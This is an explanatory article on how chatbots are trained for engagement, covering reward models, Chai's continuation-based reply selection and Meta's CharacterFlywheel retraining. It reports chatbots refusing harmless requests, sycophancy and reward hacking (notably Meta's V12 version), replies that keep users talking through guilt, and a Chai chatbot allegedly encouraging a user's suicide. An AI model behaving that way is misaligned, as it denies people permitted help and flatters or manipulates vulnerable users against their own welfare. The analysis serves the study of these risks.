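# Engagement optimisation and the risk of manipulation in chatbot training

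## How chatbots are trained, and why engagement differs from welfare

Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a machine-learning model so that people use a product more. Companies measure use by behaviour such as messages sent, days active, return visits or clicks. The practice developed on social media, where ranking algorithms prioritise posts that a user will probably click on, answer or linger over. Companies can easily apply it to chatbots such as ChatGPT because they can record what users do and train the next version of the model on those records.

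The worry is that how much people use a product is at best an indirect sign of their welfare, meaning how well their lives go, including by their own considered judgement. A chatbot can raise usage by helping people, but also by flattering them or prolonging conversations that could have ended. Whether training on usage figures produces manipulative chatbots, and whether those chatbots then hurt anyone, are separate empirical questions, and both depend on how the training works.

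### From text predictor to chatbot

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Developers correct this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on thousands of prompts paired with good answers until it learns to answer questions.

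Good examples do not teach a model which of two decent answers people like better. Preference training does. For a prompt x the model writes two replies, y₁ and y₂, and a person picks one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which gives any reply a single score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

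P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a person who sees prompt x prefers y₁ to y₂. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every reply's score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. A score therefore does not measure absolute quality, let alone benefit to the reader.

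The cheapest way to use the scores is best-of-N selection: the chatbot writes N replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the winner. The chatbot itself stays as it was. In rejection sampling the developer runs the same contest and then fine-tunes the chatbot on the winners, so that the next version writes such replies unaided. Reinforcement learning works on the chatbot more directly. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot round after round to make high-scoring replies more likely. The usual objective is:

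maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the chatbot in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible replies, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from which training began. E is the average over prompts and π's replies to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when π and π₀ assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β leaves the chatbot freer to move away from its starting point in pursuit of a higher score. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this method in 2022. According to Lambert, it used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Developers now add much more training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but preference training still shapes tone and manner.

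The drift penalty is there because the reward model's score is only a stand-in for what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between the two. Early in training, both rise together. Under stronger optimisation, the chatbot starts to produce kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's data, where the score is a poor guide and surface features start to determine it. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to represent. Padding is a common form of it. Another is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. If raters pick the agreeable reply only slightly more often than the candid one, the reward model learns that preference, and optimisation can push it much further than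 any rater would have wanted.

A developer can train the reward model to predict whether the user will send another message, without using a careful judge or comparing responses. The rest of the training process works the same way.

### What each signal leaves out

A user signal is a record of user behaviour that a company uses as training data. The older alternative is to train on the choices of paid annotators, which also have blind spots.

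| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators' choices | Which reply a hired rater picked, under written instructions | What happens to a real user who follows the advice |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval of one reply at the moment of reading | Everyone who presses nothing; whether the reply was true |
| Regenerated replies | That the user asked for another attempt | The reason: an error, the wrong tone, or an unwelcome truth |
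| Conversation length | How many messages or minutes a session ran | Whether the user was getting help, failing to get it, or unable to stop |
| Return visits | That the user came back | Whether a considered choice or a habit brought them |
| Clicks | That a text drew attention | Whether anything behind it was worth reading |

Chai, a maker of companion chatbots (chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play), chose conversation length as its engagement measure, and Meta trained its chatbot characters on several such measures. Lambert warns that developers may adopt implicit measures, such as viewing time or whether a user closes the tab, without considering how they will interact with later training and deployment. A measure can stop being informative once a model has been trained on it.

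### Why people keep using what they would not choose

Inferring people's welfare from their behaviour assumes that they do what they want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question that assumption with the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the bowl whether to refill it, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach.

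Their mathematical model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one, and counts the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. The user takes in items one after another. After each item there is a probability p that impulse carries the user straight on to the next, with no decision at all; the paper calls p the content's "moreishness". There is also a probability q that the reflective self still has something to gain from continuing. While that lasts, an item is worth v on average. Every item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

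session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line the first term covers the part of the session in which the user is still gaining something, and the second covers the part that only impulse keeps going. Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user consumes two items and gets a benefit of 4. At p = 0.5 the session runs to three items and the benefit falls to 3. At p = 0.8 it runs to six items and the benefit is zero, and beyond that point the reflective self refuses to visit. A company that tracks session length would see it triple, then drop to zero when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy but misreads the data.

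They also prove that when the most engaging content is strictly worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold users' interest for longer while giving them less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads one answer over five turns would also fit the second case, without being compulsive.

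This is theory, and the best evidence that the divergence occurs in practice comes from social media. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm over two weeks in February 2023. For each of 806 users in the United States, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of them in random order. Compared with the chronological tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked set only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political tweets 0.18 lower.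 Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site.

For political tweets, at least, greater use was associated with content that people said they did not want. The audit covered only one period, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall. What people say they want is also not the same as their welfare. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what each person said they wanted, hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

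*How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (ProMarket, 2025), written by one of the researchers, describes a field experiment that supports the same point with clearer causal evidence. For six weeks, a browser extension hid rude or hostile posts from a randomly chosen subset of 742 users, and those users spent about 9% less time on Facebook. In a companion survey of 4,120 people, respondents were 18% more likely to click through to the comments when posts were more toxic. The survey also measured welfare by how much money people would want for reading similar posts again, and found that some toxic posts lowered welfare but others did not.

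Engagement is still a useful guide to welfare. People mostly go back to what helps them, and a programmer who opens a coding assistant every morning is probably getting working code out of it. In the formulas above, when p is zero, a rise in q both lengthens sessions and benefits users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare as long as no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Return visits may be especially informative, because in their model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Long sessions alongside falling visits would then be a warning sign. Satisfaction surveys also yield orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, so a company that refused to look at behaviour would lose most of what it could learn about its users.

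The disagreement is therefore about how strongly a product appeals to impulse, which will differ between a coding assistant and an AI girlfriend. For companion chatbots, even return visits are a doubtful signal of welfare. The model assumes that users don't change, and it leaves out habit formation, which its creators acknowledge may play a major part in overconsumption.

### What counts as manipulation

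A chatbot can waste someone's time without manipulating them. Manipulation is a more serious charge, and scholars disagree about what it takes to prove it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds four components in the existing definitions.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. Preference training creates this incentive almost automatically, because it rewards anything that wins the rater's approval, including a wrong answer given in a confident tone. The incentive grows with the system's power to affect people and with the length of time over which training counts rewards, since a recommender cannot addict a user in one step. But a model may never act on an incentive, for instance because it was not trained enough to find the behaviour.

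Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system that can be "understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. The definition is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, though there is no agreed test for intent.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, in which people can see the attempt and accept or resist it. Someone who sees the pressure and yields without agreeing to it is being coerced rather than manipulated.

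*Harm* is the hardest component to establish, because it requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. Some apparent manipulation also seems benign, such as making organ donation the default on a form.

Definitions of manipulation weight these components differently. According to Carroll and colleagues' survey, Susser and co-authors require influence that is intentional and covert and that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, while Baron requires only an aim pursued with recklessness about the means. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises covertness, which it describes as steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as harmful in itself, whatever follows, because it circumvents a person's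 capacity to reason. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Most of these accounts describe influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

An optimiser can meet three of the four components of manipulation (incentive, covertness and harm) without anyone intending it. A company creates the incentive by rewarding conversation length, and the optimisation is usually covert because users rarely know what their chatbot's developer trained it to maximise. Harm can follow without anyone planning it. Definitions of manipulation differ on whether the fourth component, intent, is required. In best-of-N selection, for example, a reward model fitted to conversation length will pick out guilt-inducing replies if those keep people talking, although no part of the system has planned anything about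 the user. Requiring intent excludes such cases, while dropping the requirement means counting some accidents as manipulation.

Clear evidence that a model behaves manipulatively does not show whether the manipulation works on people. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants in three countries and found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

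## Chai: choosing the replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In March 2023 its staff published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), an early and candid account of engagement optimisation in a chatbot. They call engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot, and they set out to raise it by training on the behaviour of Chai's users. Their models are small and old by today's standards, but Chai was still describing much the same method in 2025.

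Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, recalled in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, that his first bots offered news and recipes and that nobody used them. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users, who stayed for an average of 20 minutes. Beauchamp concluded that people wanted the conversation itself, at any hour and without being judged. Conversation length looks like a natural measure of success for such a product.

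### From a user's departure to a training label

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters. Chai's engineers fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had produced bland replies. They then trained a reward model, based on the older and smaller GPT-2, to estimate from the end of a conversation the probability that the latest reply was engaging. For each reply to a user, the chatbot generated four drafts and Chai sent the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection (here, N = 4).

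Irvine and colleagues took their labels from a log of 50 million partial conversations instead of hiring annotators to rank replies. They considered annotation slow and expensive, and doubted that annotators could easily judge how engaging a reply was. Each conversation ended with a chatbot reply, and the log showed how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a different reply, and any star rating the user gave.

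The log yielded three kinds of label. A retry label counts a reply as bad if the user regenerated it. A star label counts it as good if its rating reached a chosen number of stars out of four. The continuation label depends on what the user did next. In a conversation with n chatbot replies, the label for reply number i is:

yᵢ = 1 if n − i ≥ K, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise

Here n − i is the number of messages the user sent after that reply, and K is the number needed for the reply to count as engaging, so the last K replies before the user leaves always count as failures.

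Suppose someone tells a companion chatbot that they can't sleep because of a job interview. The first three replies ask about the worry. The fourth suggests writing down the two questions they dread most, with a short answer to each, and then putting the phone away. The user writes back that this helped and says good night, the fifth reply wishes them luck, and the conversation ends. With K = 2, the first three replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0, even though the fourth was the one that helped. If the fourth reply had instead said that the character would be lonely all night, and the user had sent two more messages to comfort it, that reply would have got a 1.

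This conversation is invented, and its result is inferred from the rule, since Irvine and colleagues do not discuss such a case. A reward model also learns from millions of labels, so one unfair label has little effect. Some people leave for reasons that have little to do with the last reply, such as a bus arriving or running out of messages (Chai gave non-paying users 70 a day). But people also regularly leave just after a satisfying answer or a warm good night, as they do after a dull reply, and the continuation label is the same in both cases. Meta later trained on signals of this kind and found them easy to game.

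So the label creates an incentive to keep people from leaving. Irvine and colleagues measured how users behaved but did not analyse what sort of replies the reward model preferred, so it is unknown whether Chai's chatbot acted on that incentive. With K = 2, the label rewards anything that draws two more messages, such as a question or a cliffhanger, and gives no direct credit for building a habit over weeks.

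### What the live tests found

Chai tested its reward models on real users by randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without one, following them for at least twelve hours, and comparing mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. A reward model that beat the previous best went on to a slower test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. That test measured retention, the share of newcomers still using the app on a given day, usually the thirtieth. In a blog post, Chai Research calls retention its "north star" and conversation length an approximation that is easier to measure.

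Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages in their main measure, because a few enormous conversations can distort an average. Of 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half ran to ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% exceeded 500 and 0.1% exceeded 5,000. The limit was statistically sensible, but it excluded the conversations in which compulsive use would be most likely to appear.

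More data made the selection work better. As the training set for the reward model grew from 62,000 rows to 24 million, the gain in conversation length rose to about 50%. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points, while making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5. The gains had not levelled off at 24 million rows, and Chai had much more data to train on. According to the blog post, the app was serving over 70 million replies a day, which produced about 14 million requests for another attempt and 6 million conversation endings, but only 700,000 star ratings.

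Drafting more candidates also lengthened conversations, by 6.9% with eight drafts and about 13.6% with sixteen, compared with four. But each doubling of N doubled the computation, and delays shortened conversations, by 3% for one artificial second of waiting and 6% for two. The engineers kept N at four. Looking further ahead helped less. K = 2 beat K = 1, though the published text gives the size of the gain only as "X%", an unfilled placeholder. Values of four and eight brought no further benefit.

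The most informative experiment ran for thirty days and compared reward models trained on different labels. The figures are changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another attempt | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
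| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in retention. Predicting retries roughly doubled that gain, though it barely lengthened conversations. The margins of error, about 4.5 points either way, are too small to explain that difference, although they make it hard to tell the second and third rows apart. The pattern fits the point by Kleinberg and colleagues that longer sessions don't always mean more return visits, but it doesn't prove that the longer conversations were compulsive. The retry label may simply have been a better guide to quality, because a retry is a direct complaint about a reply.

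The paper's headline claim is that the method lengthens conversations by up to 70% and that this "translates to" over 30% better retention, but the table shows that the two figures come from different tests. The 70% comes from the short tests used to tune the system, while the reward model behind the retention gain lengthened conversations by 16.8%. Both headline figures are relative changes, and Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying retention rate. If 10% of newcomers had stayed without the reward model, a 30% improvement would mean that 13% stayed with it.

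Star ratings were a weak signal. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. Training it to predict three stars or more, and so to avoid the worst replies, lengthened conversations by about 10%.

These tests are good evidence that a small model trained on records of user behaviour can make people talk longer and return more often. Irvine and colleagues assume that people stay because they enjoy the replies, but they did not ask users about their mood, their sleep or whether they were glad of the time spent, so the tests do not show how the chatbots affected users' welfare. The paper has no section on ethics or limitations.

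### The flywheel

As future work, Irvine and colleagues propose a "data fly-wheel" that would alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. The chatbot would write candidate replies, the reward model would select one, and users would react to it. Engineers would then fine-tune the chatbot on those conversations, in which every chatbot line had been selected for engagement, and update the reward model with the new reactions. Best-of-N alone leaves the chatbot unchanged, so Chai could get its old chatbot back by switching off the reward model. The flywheel would train the preference for engaging replies into the chatbot itself, and that preference could grow with each round.

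Chai soon had parts of this in place. In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (June 2023), Lu, Korshuk and colleagues wrote that Chai frequently retrained its base model on recent user conversations and could use ratings and suggested replies to update the reward model. They presented this as a safety measure, arguing that a regularly updated model copes better with new kinds of user. The company later told Australia's online safety regulator that it was fine-tuning models on users' chat histories in the third quarter of 2025. None of this shows that Chai selected the training conversations for engagement, which would be needed for the loop to build on itself with each round of training.

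The goal had changed little by January 2024, when Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, tested a system that picks one of three small models at random for each reply. The 2023 reward-model method still filtered what each model wrote. Over thirty days, the system retained users better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The company's researchers, who measured quality by retention and time spent, concluded that it offered higher-quality conversations.

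By early 2025 Chai had about 1.4 million daily users and was generating sixteen candidates for each reply. In the interview with Latent Space, Beauchamp described a simple version of the reward model that predicts whether the user will respond. If the user won't, he said, "don't bother sending it". To compare whole models, the company had replaced most thirty-day tests with ratings from about 5,000 users per model, which took around three hours. This shifted the measure from behaviour towards stated preference, but momentary preference has its own weaknesses. Beauchamp said he could make users find any model 20% funnier by training it to swear, and wondered whether such gains were real or superficial.

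### Chai's record on safety

In the same month as the reward-model paper, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks confiding in a Chai chatbot called Eliza. According to Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), chat logs supplied by his widow included declarations of love and jealousy. She said the chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, and she believed he would otherwise still be alive. No one can test that belief, since he was already anxious and increasingly isolated, and nothing published shows that the reward model selected the messages. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that the company, not GPT-J's makers, had optimised the chatbot towards being "more emotional, fun and engaging". Chai added a message pointing users to help, but Vice's reporters could still get harmful answers about suicide when they asked for them.

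The company's published safety research from that spring also used retention to measure success. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) started from a model fine-tuned on fiction and trained versions of it on replies that users had rewritten. One version was trained only on rewrites that passed a safety filter, whose listed categories covered hate, sex and violence but not self-harm. It raised thirty-day retention by 20.6% over the original model. A version trained on all the rewrites raised it by 27.6%, or by 34.5% with an added layer that blocked unsafe replies. The researchers concluded that moderation can be good for business. Their figures, which come without margins of error, support this for the blocking layer, but retention was lower with filtered training data than with unfiltered data. If a company judges safety by retention,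 it has no reason to adopt a protection that makes people leave.

The June safety framework covered self-harm, but it measured safety by the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list of unsafe terms. This share fell after major updates, which the company took as a sign that its model was safe to deploy. A word list can catch slurs and explicit language, but it would miss a character pleading with someone to stay, because every word in such a message is harmless on its own.

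More recent evidence comes from *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which the Australian regulator eSafety published in 2026 and which covers July to September 2025. Chai reported that it removed harmful material from its training data, penalised toxic outputs during fine-tuning, and used a reward model to block harmful replies on the models it hosted. The same method of selecting replies can therefore be used for different goals, depending on what the reward model is trained to score. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on trust and safety and no robust age checks, and it took no action when it found that users were under age.

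The findings on self-harm are hard to reconcile. eSafety lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help after detecting self-harm in a message, even though Chai had announced its crisis message more than two years earlier. But Chai told the regulator that a separate model responded to such messages with "resources and de-escalation". The regulator did not test the companies' answers. On 8 March 2026 Chai said it no longer offered free access in Australia, though paying subscribers there can still chat with its characters.

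## Meta: fifteen generations of characters trained for engagement

Meta used engagement to repeatedly retrain the chatbot behind its AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, whereas Chai's 2023 method filtered the output of an unchanged chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on work done at Meta, describes fifteen versions dated from March 2024 to March 2025. It defines the goal as improving the breadth and depth of user engagement.

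The characters come from AI Studio, which Meta (2024) opened to people in the United States on 29 July 2024. Anyone could give a character a name, a personality and a tone, and share it. The launch examples included a guide to local dining customs, a dog that offers affirmations and a stress ball for hard days at work. One language model generates every character's replies, and its input includes the character's description along with the conversation. Seven versions of that model came before the launch and eight after it.

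### One turn of the flywheel

A training algorithm cannot raise engagement directly, because engagement measures what people do and no formula connects it to the numbers inside a language model. Nie and colleagues compare the problem to climbing a mountain without a map, where they sample the nearby ground, estimate which way is up, take a step and repeat. After the launch, each step took about three to six weeks.

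A cycle begins when a new version goes live and conversations accumulate. Software discards those that fail privacy and safety checks, removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. At least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no more than 3% may come from any one character. The engineers also balance short conversations against long ones, partly for what they call "power user retention".

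Trained annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and rank the replies by how engaging they are. In some tasks they chat with the character themselves and judge it turn by turn. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite weak replies. The engineers drop pairs of replies that differ too much in length or emoji count, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer replies just because they are longer or have more emoji.

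Meta trains its main reward models on these rankings, using the Bradley–Terry formula. What counts as engaging is partly a matter of taste. When three annotators judged each pair, the reward models agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, compared with 71–73% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Meta also trains smaller models on live traffic to predict what a user will do after a reply, such as write back within ten minutes or press the thumbs-up button.

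Meta uses its reward models, which can score far more replies than annotators could read, for rejection sampling. It adds the best of several candidate replies to the training data only if that reply's score passes a threshold. Chai had proposed a similar step as future work. Some candidates come from a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta considers too costly to run for users.

Meta fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the winners, along with safety examples, general training data and fixes for known faults. Each version seems to start again from Llama, so only the data and the reward models build up from cycle to cycle. Meta then runs a short round of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The engineers use this step to patch urgent safety and style problems.

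Meta then applies reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The chatbot writes the next reply to a fixed conversation history, and only that reply is scored. Carroll and colleagues had observed that the incentive to influence people grows with the period over which training counts rewards. By that reasoning, Meta's set-up gives the model little direct incentive to build a habit in users over weeks, because a reply earns no reward for bringing the user back the next day.

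The last step does take the following days into account. Meta typically gives the new version to a random 10% of eligible users, keeps another random 10% on the current one and compares the two groups for seven days. The results influence later training decisions. For example, the engineers changed their reinforcement learning algorithm because the new one raised engagement breadth by 1.52%. Choosing among a handful of training recipes shapes the model much less than reinforcement learning does, but it favours whatever brings people back within the week.

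### Breadth and depth

Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters, averaged over everyone in the group, including those who never open a chat. Depth measures how much the active users do. For a group of n users:

breadth = (Ȳ₁ + Ȳ₂ + … + Ȳₙ) / n

depth = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ)

Ȳᵢ is the fraction of days in the test on which user i was active. Sᵢ is that user's total engagement over the week, apparently the number of messages sent, since the appendix gives "total sends" as its example. Aᵢ is 1 if Sᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Nie and colleagues report each result as a lift, the percentage by which the test group's figure exceeds the control group's.

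Suppose four people in a group of ten chat during the week. They are active on 7, 3, 2 and 2 days and send 200, 30, 20 and 10 messages. Breadth is 14 active days out of a possible 70, or 20%. Depth is 260 messages divided by four people, or 65. If the heaviest user sends 252 messages instead of 200 and nobody else changes, depth rises by 20%, as it would if all four sent 20% more messages. Depth also rises, by 28%, if the lightest user stops chatting, because that person drops out of the average.

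The loss of the user would show up in breadth, which would fall to 17%. But neither figure shows whether everyone chatted slightly more in a given week or a few people chatted for hours. Nie and colleagues publish averages and margins of error, but not how use was spread across people. Unlike Chai, they mention no cap on very long conversations, so any compulsive use would have counted towards success.

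### What the live tests found

The table gives the results for the eight versions released after the launch, each tested against the model then in use. The ± figures are approximate 95% margins of error. A win rate is how often the reward model rates the new version's reply above the old version's, so 50% means no difference. Internal traffic means chats by contractors and Meta's research and content staff.

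| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
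| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

V14 produced the headline gain in breadth, a record 8.8%, and also raised depth by 11.2%. The headline gain in depth, 19.4%, came from V13. V11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but in their figures V8's breadth fell slightly and only V10, V11, V13 and V14 improved both by more than the margin of error.

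If the eight depth results multiplied, active users would have been sending about 74% more messages by the end. No experiment tested this by comparing V15 with V7, and part of a one-week gain may be due to novelty. Nie and colleagues also say that model updates do not account for all the growth in engagement over the period.

Some of the gains came mostly from pictures rather than conversation. V9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% and accounted for all of that version's gain. V10 could also send pictures unasked when it judged that they would enrich the chat, and Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of its improvement.

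A model trained on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than one trained from the same starting point on conversations with earlier versions. Reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' preferred reply 72.5% of the time on that month's logged conversations, but only 55.8% of the time on November's (guessing would score 50%). Engagement optimisation of this kind therefore needs a constant supply of new conversations, and each version learns from conversations that its predecessor helped to shape.

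### The V12 failure

The reward model scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, the highest figure in the series. But active users engaged 2.9% less, and people came back no more often than before.

The 43.7% win rate on internal traffic had been an early warning, because it meant the same kind of scoring favoured the older version there. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. They also mention heavy emoji use, although in their results table only 16.7% of V12's replies contain emojis, compared with 27.8% of V1's.

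A second reward model, which Meta uses as a check against reward hacking, did little to expose the problem. It compares two replies instead of scoring each alone. It gave V12 a win rate of 66.8%, not far above the 64.0% it later gave the successful V14. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they were likely to miss the same flaws.

Meta then adopted a rule that reward-model win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The rule limits how far one version can move from the last before the engineers collect new data. There is little evidence for the 65% figure in particular, since V11 scored 66.5% on user traffic and V14 scored 68.1%, and those two versions had the largest breadth gains. Nie and colleagues say that V13 to V15 kept to the limit, but V14 exceeded it. V12 stands out in the table for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, and Meta now also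 treats a wide gap as a warning.

V12 counted as a failure because people used it less. A version that kept people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving would have looked like a success in the same test. The 65% ceiling helps stop a faulty reward model from undermining Meta's engagement target, but it doesn't address the harm that pursuing that target could do to users.

### Why Meta held back from training directly on user signals

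Meta's engineers built models to predict whether a real user would continue the conversation, react with a heart, press thumbs up or thumbs down, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up ranked versions much as the annotators' preferences did. Nie and colleagues nevertheless found the models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could too easily exploit their errors.

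Delayed feedback is one source of error. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and press it later, once they have a concrete answer. The thumbs-up model therefore scores wordy answers higher than questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.

Users also tend to press thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks, good nights and flattery are common. The model then attributes the user's approval of the whole conversation to the flattery. Nie and colleagues liken the result to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Chai's continuation label has the opposite flaw, because it penalises the same farewells.

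Approval also varies with the kind of conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between romantic role-play and image requests, for example. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly well by identifying the kind of chat, without evaluating the reply. If romance drew more approval, a chatbot trained on such a model might learn to flirt with people who had asked for something else. The reward models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages and too little to the latest reply, because someone who has enjoyed ten replies will probably react well to the eleventh.

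All four objections concern accuracy. Nie and colleagues do not argue that training on continuation would be bad for users, and they encourage more research on using these signals in reinforcement learning. Meta also kept using the predicted chances of a continued conversation and a thumbs-up as additional scores when ranking candidate replies for the training data. The likelihood that someone will write back therefore still affects which replies the next version imitates. This influence is weaker than in reinforcement learning because the ranking is limited to replies that existing models have already written.

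An advantage of making annotators the main source of reward is that they are probably harder to hook than some users, because they are not talking to the character out of loneliness or attachment. But they were asked to choose the more engaging reply, so their choices still rewarded engagement.

Even a trait that earns no reward can spread. In one experiment, the engineers removed emojis from the reward model's input, so using them earned the chatbot no reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the chatbot copied and amplified the style of earlier messages. Meta responded by cleaning up the conversations used in training. Flattery or clinginess might spread in the same way, but Nie and colleagues do not report tracking either.

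### Warmer replies, and no measure of welfare

According to an AI judge, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in V1 to 63.0% in V8, and the share with a preachy tone fell from 26.9% in V3 to 18.6% in V6. The fall in preachiness took place entirely before the public launch, and the rise in positive sentiment mostly before it. Neither series covers the later versions with the largest engagement gains.

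Nie and colleagues describe the newer replies as more uplifting and supportive, and many users would surely prefer them, but the judge did not assess whether the support was warranted. If a user said they had decided to stop taking their prescribed medicine, a cheerful reply from the character would probably count as positive, cooperative and free of preaching, while one that urged them to call their doctor first might do worse on all three. Sycophancy would improve these scores, as genuine warmth would, and Meta published no measure that separates the two.

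Meta did run safety filters. Automatic classifiers check characters when people create or change them, and block publication of any that fail a required rule. Human reviewers handle uncertain cases and characters that users report. During chats, the system blocks unsafe messages from either side. Before a new model goes live, it must pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Nie and colleagues don't report how often harmful replies got through, but they do report how often the model refused harmless requests. Their results table shows this rate falling from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15 on user traffic, although their text gives much lower figures.

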